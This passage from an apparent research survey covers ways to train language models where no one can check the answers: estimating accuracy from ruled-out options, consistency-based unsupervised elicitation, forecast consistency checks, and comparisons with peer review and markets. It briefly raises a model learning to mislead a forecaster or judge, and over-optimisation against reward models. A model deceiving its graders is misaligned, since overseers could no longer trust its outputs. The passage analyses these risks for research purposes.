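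Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer. An equally precise estimate takes about 3.9 times as many labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore also combined the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise kind. The table compares the estimates with accuracy measured from all the correct answers. The ± figures show how much the estimates varied across three runs.

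| Test | All correct answers | Ruled-out options only | Both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% ± 1.6 |
| MedQA, medicine | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 65.1% ± 1.4 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.9% ± 3.8 |

The combined estimate was usually close and much steadier, but it missed by almost six points on GPQA, where the small sample of correct answers happened to make the model look too good.

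The researchers also used the estimates to guide two programs that search for better ways of prompting and combining language models. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, MATH and a set of medical abstracts, which shows that the signal can guide a search. However, the researchers tried both the raw share $\hat{q}$ and the corrected estimate and reported whichever worked better. They did not use the signal to change a model's parameters.

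No specialist took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the labels from known answers, so every label was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies them. If there are four options and specialists wrongly rule out their own field 10% of the time when it contains the answer, a model that is always right will appear about 90% accurate.

The method also requires a list of options that includes the right answer. It could help locate a software fault if the engineers for each component confirm that theirs is working. But if the fault comes from an interaction between two components that each work properly alone, every engineer may rule out their own and nobody will find it. The hardest questions that cross several fields may often be like this.

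### Labels that predict one another

A model's own answers can provide a signal if they fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. They score a set of labelled examples $D$ as

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\, D_{-i}) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the rest of the set, which the model reads before it predicts that label. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same addition problem as correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

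The search begins with a few randomly labeled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability based on the other labeled examples, and repairs contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it does not settle on the first passable set of labels. The model then trains on the final labels.

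The contradiction count prevents a trivial solution in which every label is "true". Each label would then be perfectly predictable from the rest, but two conflicting answers to the same sum would both be labelled true.

Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones for answering questions about common misconceptions and checking mathematical solutions. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which chatbot response was better. It also worked better than training on human labels for guessing an author's gender from a blog post, a task models do much better than people. Like weak-to-strong training, the method mainly brings out what a model has already learned.

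That is also its main limit. Wen and colleagues tried to recover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance. Nothing in the model made that preference a more natural way to sort poems than any other, so the search could not find it without an outside label.

A set of labels can also be consistent but wrong. An astronomer in 1500 could have labelled hundreds of statements about the heavens according to Ptolemy's system, and each label would have been easy to predict from the others. Like human labels, consistency can't show whether a model has learned what is true or only what people would say.

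Consistency checks can also test forecasts long before the outcomes are known. If a model gives an event a 40% chance by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028, at least one forecast must be wrong. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, training on short-term questions reduced such contradictions by 44% on one measure, on questions reaching as far as 2028. This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting. But a forecaster who knows nothing can pass many of these checks by giving every event and its opposite a 50% chance.

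### The comparison with scientific progress

Scientists have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew, which is what developers want from models on tasks that nobody can judge. Scientists' methods resemble several of the training signals. Experiments and practical results correspond to training on outcomes, and peer review corresponds to training on the verdicts of a reward model, a model grader or the judge of a debate.

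Peer review works fairly well in mathematics, where others can check a proof. In some other fields, researchers learned to analyse their data in many ways until something looked significant, and many published findings failed to replicate. This closely resembles over-optimisation against a reward model, so the example of peer review gives no special reason to trust judges who cannot check the result.

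A more promising idea comes from markets, where an investor may reward an inventor with funding years before anyone knows whether the invention works. Similarly, a developer could train one model to forecast on settled questions, then reward a second model for evidence or arguments that change the first model's forecasts. This could provide a training signal for questions that will take years to settle. However, the second model might learn to mislead the forecaster, as debaters mislead judges, unless enough of the questions are eventually settled to expose the deception.

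Much scientific progress comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and publish what they find, even when they fail. Developers can imitate this effort by letting a model use a lot of computation on a problem and then training it to reach the result directly, much as in amplification. The researchers' good faith in sharing what they learn is harder to imitate, and rewarding outcomes does not produce it. A company that makes a valuable discovery often has good reason to keep it secret, and a model can earn a perfect Brier score without revealing why it expects an event.

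Philosophy is the hardest case for the comparison because it has few experiments and no market whose results eventually show who was right. Its progress depends heavily on people who are trying to find the truth and can recognise a good argument. Developers cannot assume that a model has either quality, because they need the training signal to produce both.
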